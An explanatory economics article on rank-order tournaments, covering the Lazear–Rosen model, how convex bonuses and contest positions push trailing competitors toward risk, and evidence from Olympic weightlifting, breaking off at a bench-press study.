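# Rank-order tournaments and risk-taking by competitors who are behind

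## How payment by rank works

A rank-order tournament is a contest in which the organiser sets the prizes in advance and awards them by order of performance, whatever the margin. Olympic medals work this way, as do sales contests and promotions when several managers compete for one vacancy. Economists study how hard such contests make people work, and whether they lead people, especially those who are behind, to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Lazear and Rosen (1981) began the theory by studying work rather than risk. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, they tried to explain why firms so often pay people for their rank rather than for what they produce.

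### Two contestants, two prizes

Suppose that Anna and Ben sell the same product for the same firm. The firm could pay a piece rate, which is a fixed sum for each unit sold. Anna's pay would then depend only on her own sales. Or the firm could announce a prize W₁ for whoever sells more and a smaller prize W₂ for the other. Anna would then earn the same whether she outsold Ben by one unit or by a thousand. The difference W₁ − W₂ is the prize gap, which Lazear and Rosen call the spread.

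In their model each worker's output has two parts:

q = μ + ε

The first part, μ, is investment, the average output that a worker builds up through training and effort. Each worker chooses μ at a cost of C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. The second part, ε, is luck, which averages zero and which nobody controls. Its variance measures how widely a worker's possible results spread around their average, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The firm observes output but cannot tell how much of it came from investment and how much from luck. For now, everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

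The piece rate provides the benchmark. At a rate of r per unit Anna earns rμ − C(μ) on average, so she invests until one more unit of μ would cost her r. Firms compete for workers and bid r up to V. Writing C′ for marginal cost, the cost of one further unit, the result is

C′(μ) = V

and this is efficient, because workers make every investment that is worth more than it costs and no others.

Now take the contest. If P is Anna's chance of winning, she expects P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C(μ). She wins when her investment and luck together exceed Ben's, which is to say when

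μ(Anna) − μ(Ben) > ε(Ben) − ε(Anna).

The right-hand side is the luck difference, Ben's luck minus Anna's. Let g be its density, a curve whose height at any point shows how likely the luck difference is to fall close to that point. If Anna invests a little more, she wins a few contests that she would have lost narrowly, and her chance of winning rises by g(μ(Anna) − μ(Ben)) for each unit of extra investment. Each win gained this way is worth the prize gap. She therefore invests until

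C′(μ(Anna)) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(μ(Anna) − μ(Ben)).

Ben solves the same problem from the other side. Since the two are alike, they invest the same amount in equilibrium, the state in which neither can gain by changing course alone. The difference in investment is then zero, and the condition becomes

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Anna and Ben each win half the time, and luck alone decides who wins. Both still invest, because either would lose more often if they invested less. The term g(0) measures how common near ties are. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) explain in *Robust Tournaments* that the incentive arises from near ties, since a little more effort can change anyone's rank only when the contest is nearly tied.

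The efficient prize gap follows at once. Efficiency needs C′(μ) = V, so the gap must satisfy

W₁ − W₂ = V / g(0).

Competition between firms leads them to this gap. Firms that break even pay an average prize of Vμ, which leaves each worker with Vμ − C(μ) on average, and that amount is largest when C′(μ) = V. If a firm's gap is too wide, its workers invest past the point where the extra output is worth the cost, and a rival with a narrower gap can hire them away. Adding the same amount to both prizes affects whether people enter the contest but not how much they invest. An hourly wage has a gap of zero, so it gives workers no reason to invest.

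The winner's prize is Vμ + V/2g(0) and the loser's is Vμ − V/2g(0). Lazear and Rosen interpret this as a bet in which each worker receives the average value of his or her output, Vμ, and stakes V/2g(0), with the winner taking both stakes.

### A worked example

Let luck follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The luck difference combines two independent draws, so its variance is 2σ², and the height of its curve at zero is

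g(0) = 1 / (2σ√π).

The 1981 paper misprints the formula, and M. T. Maloney corrects it in his Clemson University lecture notes, *Rank Order Tournaments*. If V = 1 and the cost of investment is C(μ) = μ²/2, marginal cost is μ. With σ = 1, g(0) is about 0.28, the efficient gap is about 3.5 and each worker invests 1.

Neither Anna nor Ben gains by investing slightly more or less than 1. If Anna raised her investment from 1 to 1.1 while Ben stayed at 1, her chance of winning would rise by about 2.8 percentage points. With a prize gap of 3.5, that is worth 0.100. Her costs would rise by 0.105, from 0.500 to 0.605, so she would lose money. Dropping to 0.9 would save her 0.095 but reduce her expected prize by about 0.100.

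When luck plays a larger role, near ties are less common, so g(0) falls and a given prize gap produces less effort. The table shows the same firm as the standard deviation of luck doubles, with prizes set so that it breaks even in each case.

| Standard deviation of luck | Prize gap | Investment | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Worker's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 1 | 2.77 | −0.77 | 0.50 |
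| 2, gap unchanged | 3.54 | 0.5 | 2.27 | −1.27 | 0.375 |
| 2, gap adjusted | 7.09 | 1 | 4.54 | −2.54 | 0.50 |

If the prize gap stays the same, investment halves, but if the firm doubles the gap, investment returns to 1 and the worker's average gain also recovers. Maloney asks his students how this can hold as luck grows without limit. It holds mathematically, but the loser's prize is already negative in the first row and keeps falling, so workers must be able to afford the payment when they lose and must not mind the risk.

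Payment by rank also fails when luck matters too little. With σ = 0.25, the efficient prize gap would be about 0.89. Two workers who both invest 1 would each expect to collect half of that, 0.44, on top of the loser's prize, at a cost of 0.50. Either would do better to invest nothing and accept defeat, so both investing 1 is no longer an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen made the general point that contests work "only when chance is a significant factor."

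Variance is only a rough guide to how much luck weakens effort. It works well when luck is normally distributed, but Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare two other distributions over the range from −1 to 1. In the first, most luck falls near zero, and in the second, most falls near the two extremes. The second has three times the variance, yet two contestants make the same effort under both because near ties are equally common. With four or more contestants and a single prize, effort is even lower under the first distribution, despite its lower variance. More luck reliably reduces effort, whatever the prizes and number of contestants, only when it stretches the whole distribution so that no two percentiles move closer together.

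### Why a firm would pay by rank

If a contest and a piece rate produce the same investment and average pay, a firm needs another reason to choose the contest. Lazear and Rosen argue that it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person did. Firms tend to pay salespeople by the piece, since their output is easy to count, but a vice-president's output is hard to count. On this view, a company president's salary is largely a prize, meant to motivate everyone lower down who hopes to win it. This would explain why a vice-president who is no more skilled than the day before may earn three times as much on becoming president.

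Some evidence suggests that promotions work like this. DeVaro studied a sample of skilled workers in four American metropolitan areas and found signs that employers promote on relative performance. His estimates also fit the prediction that wider pay gaps lead workers to perform better. Because the estimates come from a model of promotion tournaments, they are better evidence that the theory can explain the data than that other theories can't.

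Another reason to pay by rank is that it protects workers from shocks that hit everyone. Suppose a recession cuts sales across the region where Anna and Ben both work. Under a piece rate, both lose income through no fault of their own. In a contest, the recession lowers both totals equally, so it doesn't change who wins. If each worker's own luck has variance 1 and the regional shock has variance 9, a piece rate exposes Anna to a variance of 10, while the comparison with Ben has a variance of only 2. Without the regional shock, the piece rate has the lower variance, at 1, while the contest's is still 2 because Anna bears Ben's luck as well as her own.

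Such exposure matters to risk-averse people, who would give up some average income for a steadier one. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) compared the best possible tournament with the best possible individual contracts for a firm with any number of risk-averse workers. Under an individual contract, pay may depend in any way on a worker's own output but on nobody else's. Without a common shock, individual contracts do better, since a rival's result contains no information about Anna's effort and only adds noise to her pay. If the common shock is spread widely enough, the tournament does better, because a worker's own output becomes such an unreliable guide to effort that the firm's best individual contract offers no incentive at all. As the number of workers grows, the tournament comes to do as well as a firm that could observe the shock, because a worker's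 place among hundreds of colleagues reveals almost exactly how he or she did apart from the shock.

These results depend on a shock that adds the same amount to everyone's output. Green and Stokey also grant that a tournament discards information because it uses only the order of results, not the distances between them. They answer that the firm can design its best tournament without knowing how the common shock behaves, which is an advantage when conditions keep changing.

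Lazear and Rosen could not say in general when contests beat piece rates for risk-averse workers with no common shock, so they calculated examples. In one, workers with an outside income of 100 preferred the contest when the variance of luck was below about 3, while those with an outside income of 25 preferred it only when the variance was below 0.2.

### Targets and convex payoffs

Lazear and Rosen point out that a firm can get the same investment from Anna without having her compete against Ben. It can set a target and pay her one amount for missing it and a larger amount for reaching it. A target also makes it easy to see how a prize can change a person's taste for risk.

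Suppose a firm pays Anna a $10,000 bonus if she sells at least 100 units this year. She can serve her regular customers and sell exactly 90 units, or pursue a single large client and sell either 70 or 110 with equal probability. Both plans average 90 units, but the safe one earns her no bonus and the risky one earns her a bonus of $5,000 on average. Under a piece rate of $100 a unit, both plans would pay $9,000 on average, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

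Anna's bonus is a convex payoff for someone expecting to sell 90 units. With a convex payoff, a good result adds more than an equally bad one takes away, so added variance raises the average payoff. Selling twenty more units than expected earns her $10,000, while selling twenty fewer loses her nothing. She can gain even from a gamble that lowers her expected sales. An equal chance of selling 60 or 110 units averages only 85 units, but it pays her $5,000 on average.

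Anna's position relative to the target matters as much as the bonus. Had she been on course for 110 units, the safe plan would have earned the full $10,000, while a gamble between 90 and 130 would have earned half that on average. The bonus therefore encourages her to gamble when she is below the target and to play safe when she is above it. Some pay schemes stay convex on both sides of the target and can reward gambling even from above it. If the firm paid $500 for each unit beyond the hundredth, Anna would earn $5,000 for certain at 110 units and $7,500 on average from the gamble between 90 and 130.

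*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies a worker who sees how things are going and can then add any gamble that leaves average output unchanged. It shows that the worker gambles wherever the contract makes his or her utility convex in output. With this freedom, Anna at 90 units would look for a nine-in-ten chance of exactly 100 units and a one-in-ten chance of none, which averages 90 units and is worth $9,000 to her. From 50 units she could find a gamble worth $5,000. Up to the target, the all-or-nothing bonus therefore pays her an average of $100 a unit with a great deal of risk, and the firm would lose nothing by offering her $100 a unit instead. This is roughly the paper's general result. A firm does at least as well with pay that gives no reason to gamble, and if the worker is risk-neutral and the firm cannot make him or her pay for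 failure beyond some limit, a linear contract is best. Where gambling is costly to the worker, the best contract is still somewhat convex, but not enough to make the worker gamble.

Michael Jensen came to a similar recommendation from company cases. His *Paying People to Lie* (2003) describes a maker of heavy equipment whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great expense so they could book the sales in time for their bonuses. Managers at another company saw in November that they would miss their target and then announced the largest quarterly loss in its history. This fits the idea that a manager who has already lost this year's bonus gains by recording costs now that would otherwise reduce next year's results. Jensen wanted firms to remove every kink and jump from pay, though he conceded that evidence on the costs was not extensive.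 The managers in his cases were shifting results between periods rather than taking risks, but Barron and colleagues show that in their model a worker who can shift sales between periods exploits the same convexity as one who can add risk.

A prize for rank contains a jump like the one in Anna's bonus, with the rival's output in place of the target. Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model cannot exploit this jump. Their contest lasts a single period and both workers commit their investment before any result comes in, so nobody is ever ahead or behind. The workers also cannot take more risk, because they have no choice over the variance of luck. Lazear and Rosen state this assumption in their first footnote. They add that it makes no difference when workers are risk-neutral, and that risk-averse workers, given the choice, would tend to be too cautious.

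The worked example gives some reason to doubt the first half of that. If Anna and Ben both doubled the standard deviation of their luck after the firm had announced its prizes, each would still win half the time, but each would invest 0.5 instead of 1, at a cost of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Research on risk-taking in tournaments starts by dropping that footnote's assumption. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose their variance as well as their investment and found a single equilibrium, with excessive risk and little effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let them choose the whole distribution of their luck.

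## When variance raises the chance of winning

Suppose now that Anna and Ben can see the score and choose how much risk to take. One month of the sales contest remains, and only first place wins a prize, so the contest is winner-take-all. Ben, the leader, is 10 units ahead of Anna, the trailer. For now, both have decided how hard to work and expect to sell the same number of units in the last month. Anna can still choose which customers to pursue, and so how variable her sales will be.

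If Ben takes no risk, Anna wins only by beating her own average by more than 10 units. When her luck follows the normal distribution with standard deviation σ, her chance of doing so is

P = Φ(−10/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. With a standard deviation of 5 she wins 2.3% of the time, with 10 she wins 15.9%, and with 20 she wins 30.9%. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the size of every surprise. A month that would have been 6 units above average is now 12 above, which turns a defeat into a win. A month that would have been 6 below is now 12 below, which changes nothing, since she would have lost anyway.

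A competitor who is behind may therefore accept a gamble that lowers her average. Suppose the customers who would give Anna a standard deviation of 20 also buy 5 fewer units on average. She then needs a surprise of 15 units rather than 10, but she still wins 22.7% of the time, about ten times as often as with a standard deviation of 5. Her average could fall by as much as 30 units before her chance of winning dropped back to 2.3%. Variance alone cannot make her the favourite, because her chance approaches one half as variance grows but never reaches it.

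Ben's interest is the opposite. The contest turns on the difference between their two results, and if their luck is independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of their variances. A leader who is D units ahead wins with probability

Φ(D / √(σ(Anna)² + σ(Ben)²)).

Any variance that Ben adds helps Anna just as her own does. The table gives her chance of winning from 10 units behind.

| Anna's standard deviation | Ben's is 0 | Ben's is 10 | Ben's is 20 |
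|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 18.6% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 32.7% |
| 20 | 30.9% | 32.7% | 36.2% |

Ben, who is ahead, does best by taking no risk, and Anna does best by taking as much as she can, whatever the other does. Cutting variance to protect a lead is called locking in. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) prove that these strategies are best for any two players whose luck follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak, however small the lead. They credit Bronars (1987) with first noticing that when players can react partway through a contest, the leader gains from less risk and the trailer from more.

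The proof needs a limit on variance, because without one Anna would choose unlimited variance and win half the time despite Ben's lead.

### Copying the trailer's bets

Ben can also protect his lead by copying Anna's gamble. Suppose she spends the month courting builders, who will buy a great deal if a housing bill passes and very little if it fails. If Ben doesn't respond, she wins 30.9% of the time. If he courts the same builders to the same extent, the bill affects both totals equally and he stays 10 units ahead whether or not it passes. If he copies half of her bet, the standard deviation of the difference between their totals falls from 20 to 10, and her chance of winning falls to 15.9%. Sailors call this covering. The boat in front turns whenever the boat behind turns, so that both sail in the same wind.

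Anna therefore needs risk that Ben does not share. Chen and colleagues make the same point about investment funds. If a trailing fund takes systematic risk, which comes from movements of the whole market, the leader can take the same risk and keep its lead. In their equilibrium, the funds take only idiosyncratic risk, which comes from holdings that rivals do not have.

When the only gamble available is one that both competitors can make, the leader may take more risk than the trailer. Suppose the bet has a 40% chance of gaining more than Ben's lead and a 20% chance of losing more than it. If both bet or both abstain, Ben wins. Anna wins only if she alone bets and makes the large gain, or Ben alone bets and takes the large loss. Ben wants to make the same choice as Anna, and she wants to make a different one, so each has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, Ben bets two times in three and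 Anna one time in three. He bets more often because the large gain is more likely than the large loss, which makes it riskier for him to abstain when Anna bets than to bet when she abstains. According to Chen and colleagues, Taylor (2003) found this reversal in a game between two funds that choose between a risky asset and a safe one.

### More than one rival

Adding a third player changes the leader's problem even when nobody can copy anyone. Suppose that Anna and a third seller, Clara, are tied behind Ben, and that each has a standard deviation of 20, the maximum allowed. Ben now has to beat whichever of them does better. Since either may have a lucky month, the distribution of the better result is higher than that of a single rival's result and has a longer upper tail. Its most likely value is about 10 units above either rival's average.

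This makes it dangerous to avoid risk when holding a small lead. The table compares Ben's chances of winning if he takes no risk and if he takes as much risk as his rivals.

| Ben's lead | One rival, no risk | One rival, full risk | Two rivals, no risk | Two rivals, full risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 63.8% | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 20 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 63.4% |

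With a lead of 5 over two rivals, the better of them would probably overtake Ben if he took no risk, so he gambles for the same reason as Anna. With a lead of 20, he would probably win without risk, so he takes none. Chen and colleagues show in general that the leader takes full risk when the lead is below the most likely value of the best rival's result, and no risk when it is above both that value and the median, which the best rival exceeds half the time. Between the two, there is a critical lead at which the best choice jumps from full risk to none. Here the median is 10.9 units, so the switch comes at a lead of roughly 10 or 11. If nine rivals were tied behind Ben, the median would be about 29 units.

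In this model, players who are behind always take full risk. So does everyone in the opening period, when nobody has a lead and each player has to beat the best of several rivals. An early lead has extra value because only the leader can benefit from locking it in. That extra value is zero for a small lead, greatest for a middling one, and lower for a very large one, because a player that far ahead will probably win anyway.

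Competitors who start at full risk cannot raise it when they fall behind, so any risk-shifting, meaning a change of variance in response to incentives during the contest, comes only from leaders who reduce their risk. Chen and colleagues test this on mutual funds. Evidence only that trailers end the contest with more risk than leaders does not show which group changed its risk.

The model assumes that all players have equal ability and that taking risks carries no penalty. It also treats second place and last place alike, so it leaves out the possibility that a player who does very badly is fired.

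### How many places pay

Many contests reward a fixed share of the contestants rather than a single winner, as when a firm promotes the top tenth of its sales staff or a university admits half of its applicants. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) found in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* that in such contests, higher variance raises a contestant's chance of winning when fewer than half win and lowers it when more than half do.

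Suppose many sellers have the same average sales, and each seller's sales are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the top tenth win, the cutoff is about 12.8 units above the average. A seller who raises her standard deviation to 15 while the rest stay at 10 will pass it 19.6% of the time instead of 10%. If the top nine tenths win, the cutoff is 12.8 units below the average, and the same change cuts her chance from 90% to 80.4%. If half win, the cutoff is the average, and raising her standard deviation doesn't change her chance.

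Similarity to the other contestants has the opposite effect to variance. When few win, a seller whose results rise and fall with everyone else's has her best months when the cutoff is also high, so she gains by being different. When most win, her main risk is a bad month that nobody else shares, so it is safer to do what the others do. Gaba and colleagues show that following the rule on variance is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other contestants choose. If few places pay, everyone therefore takes more risk, and in the example everyone's standard deviation rises to 15. The cutoff then rises to about 19.2, and each seller again has a 10% chance of winning. If the extra variance lowers average sales, they all sell less without improving their chances.

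Contestants in this setting gamble even when they aren't behind anyone, because what matters is their position relative to the cutoff. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) covers contests where standings do matter. It concludes that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position, whether the weakness comes from low average ability, a handicap or poor results in earlier rounds, and minimise it in a strong one. For some positions in between, a moderate level of variability is best.

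Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found in the laboratory that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. Participants also relied on simplified decision rules rather than working out what their rivals would do. People may therefore follow the advice about few and many winners without reasoning as the models assume, but it is less clear that they would find the critical lead against several rivals.

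Risk-taking also makes it harder for an organiser to pick the best people, because luck then decides more of the places. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) considers contests such as university admissions, where the numbers of places and applicants are both fixed. If there are enough applicants for each place, a more relaxed selection policy can reduce risk-taking without lowering the quality of the winners.

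### When effort responds to risk

In the examples above, Anna and Ben had already chosen how hard to work. Hvide's contestants choose both effort and risk, and they end up taking much risk and making little effort. They are equals, so catching up cannot be their motive. They gain because a larger role for luck lets both of them work less.

In the worked example from Lazear and Rosen's model, both players saved effort when both doubled the standard deviation of their luck. Each also gains by doubling it alone. If Anna doubles hers and Ben sees this before either invests, both invest 0.63 instead of 1, and each player's cost falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Each still wins half the time, so each is better off by 0.30. Ben then gains by doubling his too, which lowers both investments to 0.5. The firm then pays the same prizes for half the original output. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an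 Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, likens the outcome to implicit collusion.

Lazear and Rosen remark that the choice of variance makes no difference to risk-neutral workers. This is true if the workers have already made equal investments, or if the firm can foresee how much variance they will choose and widen the prize gap to match. It is false if the firm fixes the prizes first and the workers can still adjust their effort.

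Accounts differ on the timing in Hvide's model. Kräkel describes a game in which players choose risk first and effort second, while Chen and colleagues describe a simultaneous choice of both. In the worked example, the temptation to add risk exists either way. If Anna secretly doubled her standard deviation, Ben would go on investing 1, and her best response would be to cut her own investment to 0.62. She would win 43% of the time instead of 50%, lowering her expected prize by 0.24, but she would save 0.31 in effort. Working less would make her the underdog, and the added variance would reduce the resulting fall in her chance of winning.

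Players plausibly choose risk before effort when risk is built into something slow to change. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, give the example of a racing team that designs a bold or a conservative car before the season and decides how hard to push it at each race. They also consider players who both overestimate their own ability. Each believes he is the favourite, and a favourite prefers the result to depend less on luck. If the overestimate is large enough, both choose low risk, including a player who is not actually ahead. Unless the overestimate is very large, they also work harder than players who judge their ability accurately.

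### Effort and odds can conflict

Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, combine a motive to save effort with a real difference between the players. One player is more able than the other by an amount Δa, which can equally represent a head start. Both choose low or high risk, see each other's choice and then decide how hard to work. Risk affects the odds as before, so that more of it helps the underdog and hurts the favourite. It also affects effort, which in equilibrium is the same for both players:

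e = (Δw/c) · (1/s) · φ(Δa/s)

Here Δw is the prize gap, c measures the cost of effort, s is the standard deviation of the luck difference and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Effort is greatest when s equals the head start, Δa. If luck is large compared with the head start, more luck makes effort less useful and both players ease off. If luck is small compared with the head start, the contest is nearly decided and neither player tries hard. More luck gives the underdog a reason to try, and the favourite has to respond.

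A favourite can therefore prefer high risk when the contest is close and the prize is large. Suppose Ben leads by 1 unit and can choose whether the luck difference has a standard deviation of 10 or 20. Choosing 20 lowers his chance of winning from 54% to 52%. With c = 1 and a prize gap of 100, this reduces his expected prize by about 2.0, but his effort falls from 4.0 to 2.0, which reduces his effort cost by about 5.9, so he chooses 20. With a prize gap of 20, his expected prize falls by about 0.4 and his effort cost by only about 0.24, so he chooses 10. Anna, who is behind, prefers more risk in both cases.

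Kräkel and Sliwka also describe the reverse case, in which the underdog chooses low risk because high risk would lead both players to work much harder. This happens when the ability difference is large and the prize is large relative to the cost of effort. This case is harder to accept. If Anna is 20 units behind and more risk would raise the standard deviation of the luck difference from 5 to 10, her chance of winning would rise from almost zero to 2.3%. She would refuse the extra risk only if the effort that followed cost her more than 2.3% of the prize gap. But then she would do better in the riskier contest by making no effort at all, and the equilibrium in which both players work equally hard would not exist. In this example, at least, only the favourite has a good reason to depart from the usual advice.

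In Kräkel's later paper, the players value the prize differently, so their efforts are no longer equal. The one who gains less from winning works less and is the underdog. If there is no ceiling on risk, the underdog's best choice is unlimited variance, which gives both players an even chance of winning regardless of effort. With certain utility functions, the underdog is the more risk-averse player, who therefore chooses the most risk. That player will receive one of two fixed prizes whatever the variance in output, and more variance makes effort unnecessary. Lazear and Rosen expected the opposite, that risk-averse workers would be too cautious. Kräkel also shows that once efforts differ, risk affects the gap between them, so an underdog may prefer low risk because it gives the better chance of winning.

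### Choosing the whole gamble, or when to stop

Gamblers can choose more about a bet than its standard deviation. In Barron and colleagues' model of bonuses, Anna could design exactly the bet she wanted, and contestants in some tournament models can do the same. Suppose Ben has 100 units and Anna has 50, and each can make any fair bet that cannot take their total below zero. If Ben simply keeps his 100, Anna can take a bet that leaves her with slightly more than 100 almost half the time and with nothing otherwise, so she wins almost as often as he does.

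Ben does better by gambling too, because if he stays where he is, Anna can choose a bet that aims for a total just above his. Suppose he takes a bet that is equally likely to leave him with any total from 0 to 200. Anna's chance of beating him with a total of x is then x/200, so any fair bet she can make from 50 wins at most 25% of the time. Her best choice is a bet that leaves her with nothing half the time and is otherwise equally likely to leave her with any total from 0 to 200. Locking in worked in the earlier examples because Anna could change only the width of a bell curve.

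In Seel and Strack's (2013) *Gambling in Contests*, contestants produce distributions of this kind by choosing when to stop. Each contestant privately watches their own total move at random, must stop if it reaches zero, and may stop at any time before that. The highest final total wins. Contestants gamble even when their totals drift downward on average. Their expected losses are greatest when this drift is moderate, because they lose little by gambling when it is slight and stop early when it is severe.

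*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which contestants can also give up. It is named after the long throw that a losing American football team makes when time is short. Two players pay a running cost to stay in the race, and whoever is in front may win at any moment. Each player can advance at a steady pace or take a risky move whose average progress may be better or worse. The trailer takes the risky move however bad its average, because a trailer can win only by getting in front. If the gap grows too wide, the trailer drops out. Without the risky move, the trailer would leave as soon as the leader had any advantage.

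In Liu's model, the leader plays safe if the risky move is worse on average than steady progress. If it is much better, both players take it all the time. If it is somewhat better but not worth taking for its own sake, the leader takes it only when the trailer is close to giving up, because a slightly larger lead would end the race and a bad outcome would still leave the leader in front. The trailer also gambles at that point, to get back into the race.

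### What the prediction assumes

The simple prediction is that the trailer gambles and the leader plays safe. It depends on several conditions:

- The prize lies above the trailer's expected result. If most contestants win, one who is a little behind the others may still be above the cutoff and should play safe.
- Finishing far behind costs no more than finishing just behind. If the worst performer loses a job or the loser of a gamble gets hurt, a trailer has something left to protect.
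- The trailer has room to add variance, and adding it does not cost too much in average performance.
- The trailer can make a bet that the leader cannot or does not copy.
- The leader faces one rival or has a large lead, and the trailer cannot shape a gamble to land just past the leader's score.
- Both players know where they stand.
- Effort is already fixed, or changes too little to outweigh the effect of risk on the odds.
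- The trailer stays in the contest.

Risk attitudes are missing from this list because, when there are two fixed prizes and effort is already settled, even a cautious competitor who is behind prefers a better chance at the larger prize. But risk attitudes can matter before a contest begins. Hopkins (2017), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, studies people with little wealth who are about to compete with richer opponents. They may take fair gambles beforehand even though they dislike risk in both consumption and prizes. They gamble less when starting wealth is more unequal.

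### Who survives a winner-take-all contest

Gambling could also become common through selection. A long-standing conjecture holds that winner-take-all contests eliminate risk-averse competitors, so that risk-takers remain. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) examined this conjecture with an evolutionary model in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. Their work was partly motivated by the many animal species in which males compete for the right to reproduce.

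The conjecture treats risk as a single quantity, but a large contest does not reward it that way. Suppose animals compete in groups of 100, only the winner has offspring, and the offspring inherit its choice between two gambles. The first gamble has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 15. The second is a long shot, with a 10% chance of gaining 20 and a loss of about 2.2 otherwise. Both average zero, but the first has a variance of 150 and the long shot has a variance of 44.

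In a contest between two animals, the high-variance gamble beats the long shot 54% of the time. In a group of 100, a single animal with the long shot wins about 10% of contests against 99 rivals with the high-variance gamble, ten times its fair share. A single animal with the high-variance gamble among 99 with the long shot wins less than once in 50,000 contests, because one of the others almost always gains 20. The long shot therefore spreads in the larger group despite its smaller variance, and animals that always picked the gamble with the larger variance would die out.

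## Weightlifters, ice hockey teams and Go programs

In most contests, researchers see only the results, so they have to infer risk-taking from how widely the results vary. This is weak evidence, because results may also vary because of nerves or poor technique. In weightlifting, ice hockey and the board game Go, researchers can see the choice directly. A lifter announces a weight before trying it, a hockey coach takes the goaltender off the ice in front of the crowd, and a programmer writes a Go program's objective into its code.

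### The announced weight

An Olympic weightlifter gets three attempts at the snatch, which takes the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which pauses at the shoulders. Before each attempt the lifter publicly names a weight. The sum of the heaviest successful lift of each kind decides the ranking. The lifter must add at least a kilogram after a success, but may repeat the weight or raise it after a failure.

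Lifters who announce a heavier weight add more to their total if they succeed, but they are more likely to fail, and a failure uses up one of their six attempts. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, therefore treat the announced weight as a measure of intended risk. They note that, at realistic weights, a person who disliked risk and cared only about the lift itself would always choose the lighter lift. The announced weight does not measure variance alone, since a heavier bar also changes the average result, but it separates what lifters attempt from what they achieve.

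Their data cover 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters succeeded in 73% of their opening snatches but only 32% of their final clean and jerks, so rankings changed a good deal. A typical lifter's best and worst positions within one competition were about six places apart. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the same lifter at different moments of the same competition, which removes differences in strength and training between athletes. They also adjusted for the previous announcement and whether that lift had succeeded.

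The table shows how much more weight a lifter announced at each interim rank (the position after the previous attempt) than the same lifter would have announced in first place.

| Interim rank | Extra weight announced (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 13 | 0.56 |

Risk-taking peaks at sixth place and then declines, and below seventeenth place it is about the same as in first. A lifter's interim rank partly reflects luck in earlier attempts, which can bias a simple comparison. Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this by looking at changes between attempts and using earlier ranks and weights to predict those changes. The peak stayed at sixth place, but the difference between first and sixth grew to at least 1.8 kg, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

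The prizes help to explain this shape. Only three lifters win medals, and announced weights differ most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where a place is worth most. A lifter in fifteenth place is further behind than one in sixth, but hardly any weight he could lift would win a medal, so a bold attempt gains him at most a few places. The gaps between lifters also matter. Lifters close behind the rival above them and well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than lifters with close rivals on both sides, and lifters in the opposite position announced 1.2 kg less.

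The estimates compare every rank with first place, so they don't directly show whether leaders cut their risk or chasers raise theirs. If lifters at the bottom, who have little to gain either way, take a normal amount of risk, then the difference comes from chasers raising theirs.

### Weaker lifts at the top

Genakos and Pagliero also found that a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed with a given weight than the same lifter in first. An extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 points, so the 1.8 kg that a sixth-placed lifter adds should lower it by roughly 2 points. The lifter therefore attempts more weight in sixth place than in first and still succeeds more often.

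This result appears only after adjusting for ability, because stronger lifters tend both to lead and to succeed. Genakos and Pagliero also tested several other explanations. The result changed little when they adjusted for the total weight already attempted, a proxy for tiredness, or for the number of places a successful lift would gain. It also changed little when they excluded the final attempt, by which point some lifters may have already secured a position.

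They think psychological pressure is the likely cause. Success rates were about 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and 9 points lower among athletes who entered both kinds of event in the same year. Lifters with many rivals close to them also failed more often. This fits their explanation, although the data don't measure pressure directly. An observer who saw only whether lifts succeeded could easily mistake a leader's nervousness for recklessness.

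### Chasing the rival above

Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, studied the bench press, in which a lifter lies on a bench and pushes the bar up from the chest. Each lifter has three attempts and must declare the next weight within about a minute of the last lift, often before seeing what the nearest rivals achieve. The competitions are amateur events without prize money. The sample has 246,521 observations from an open archive of results.

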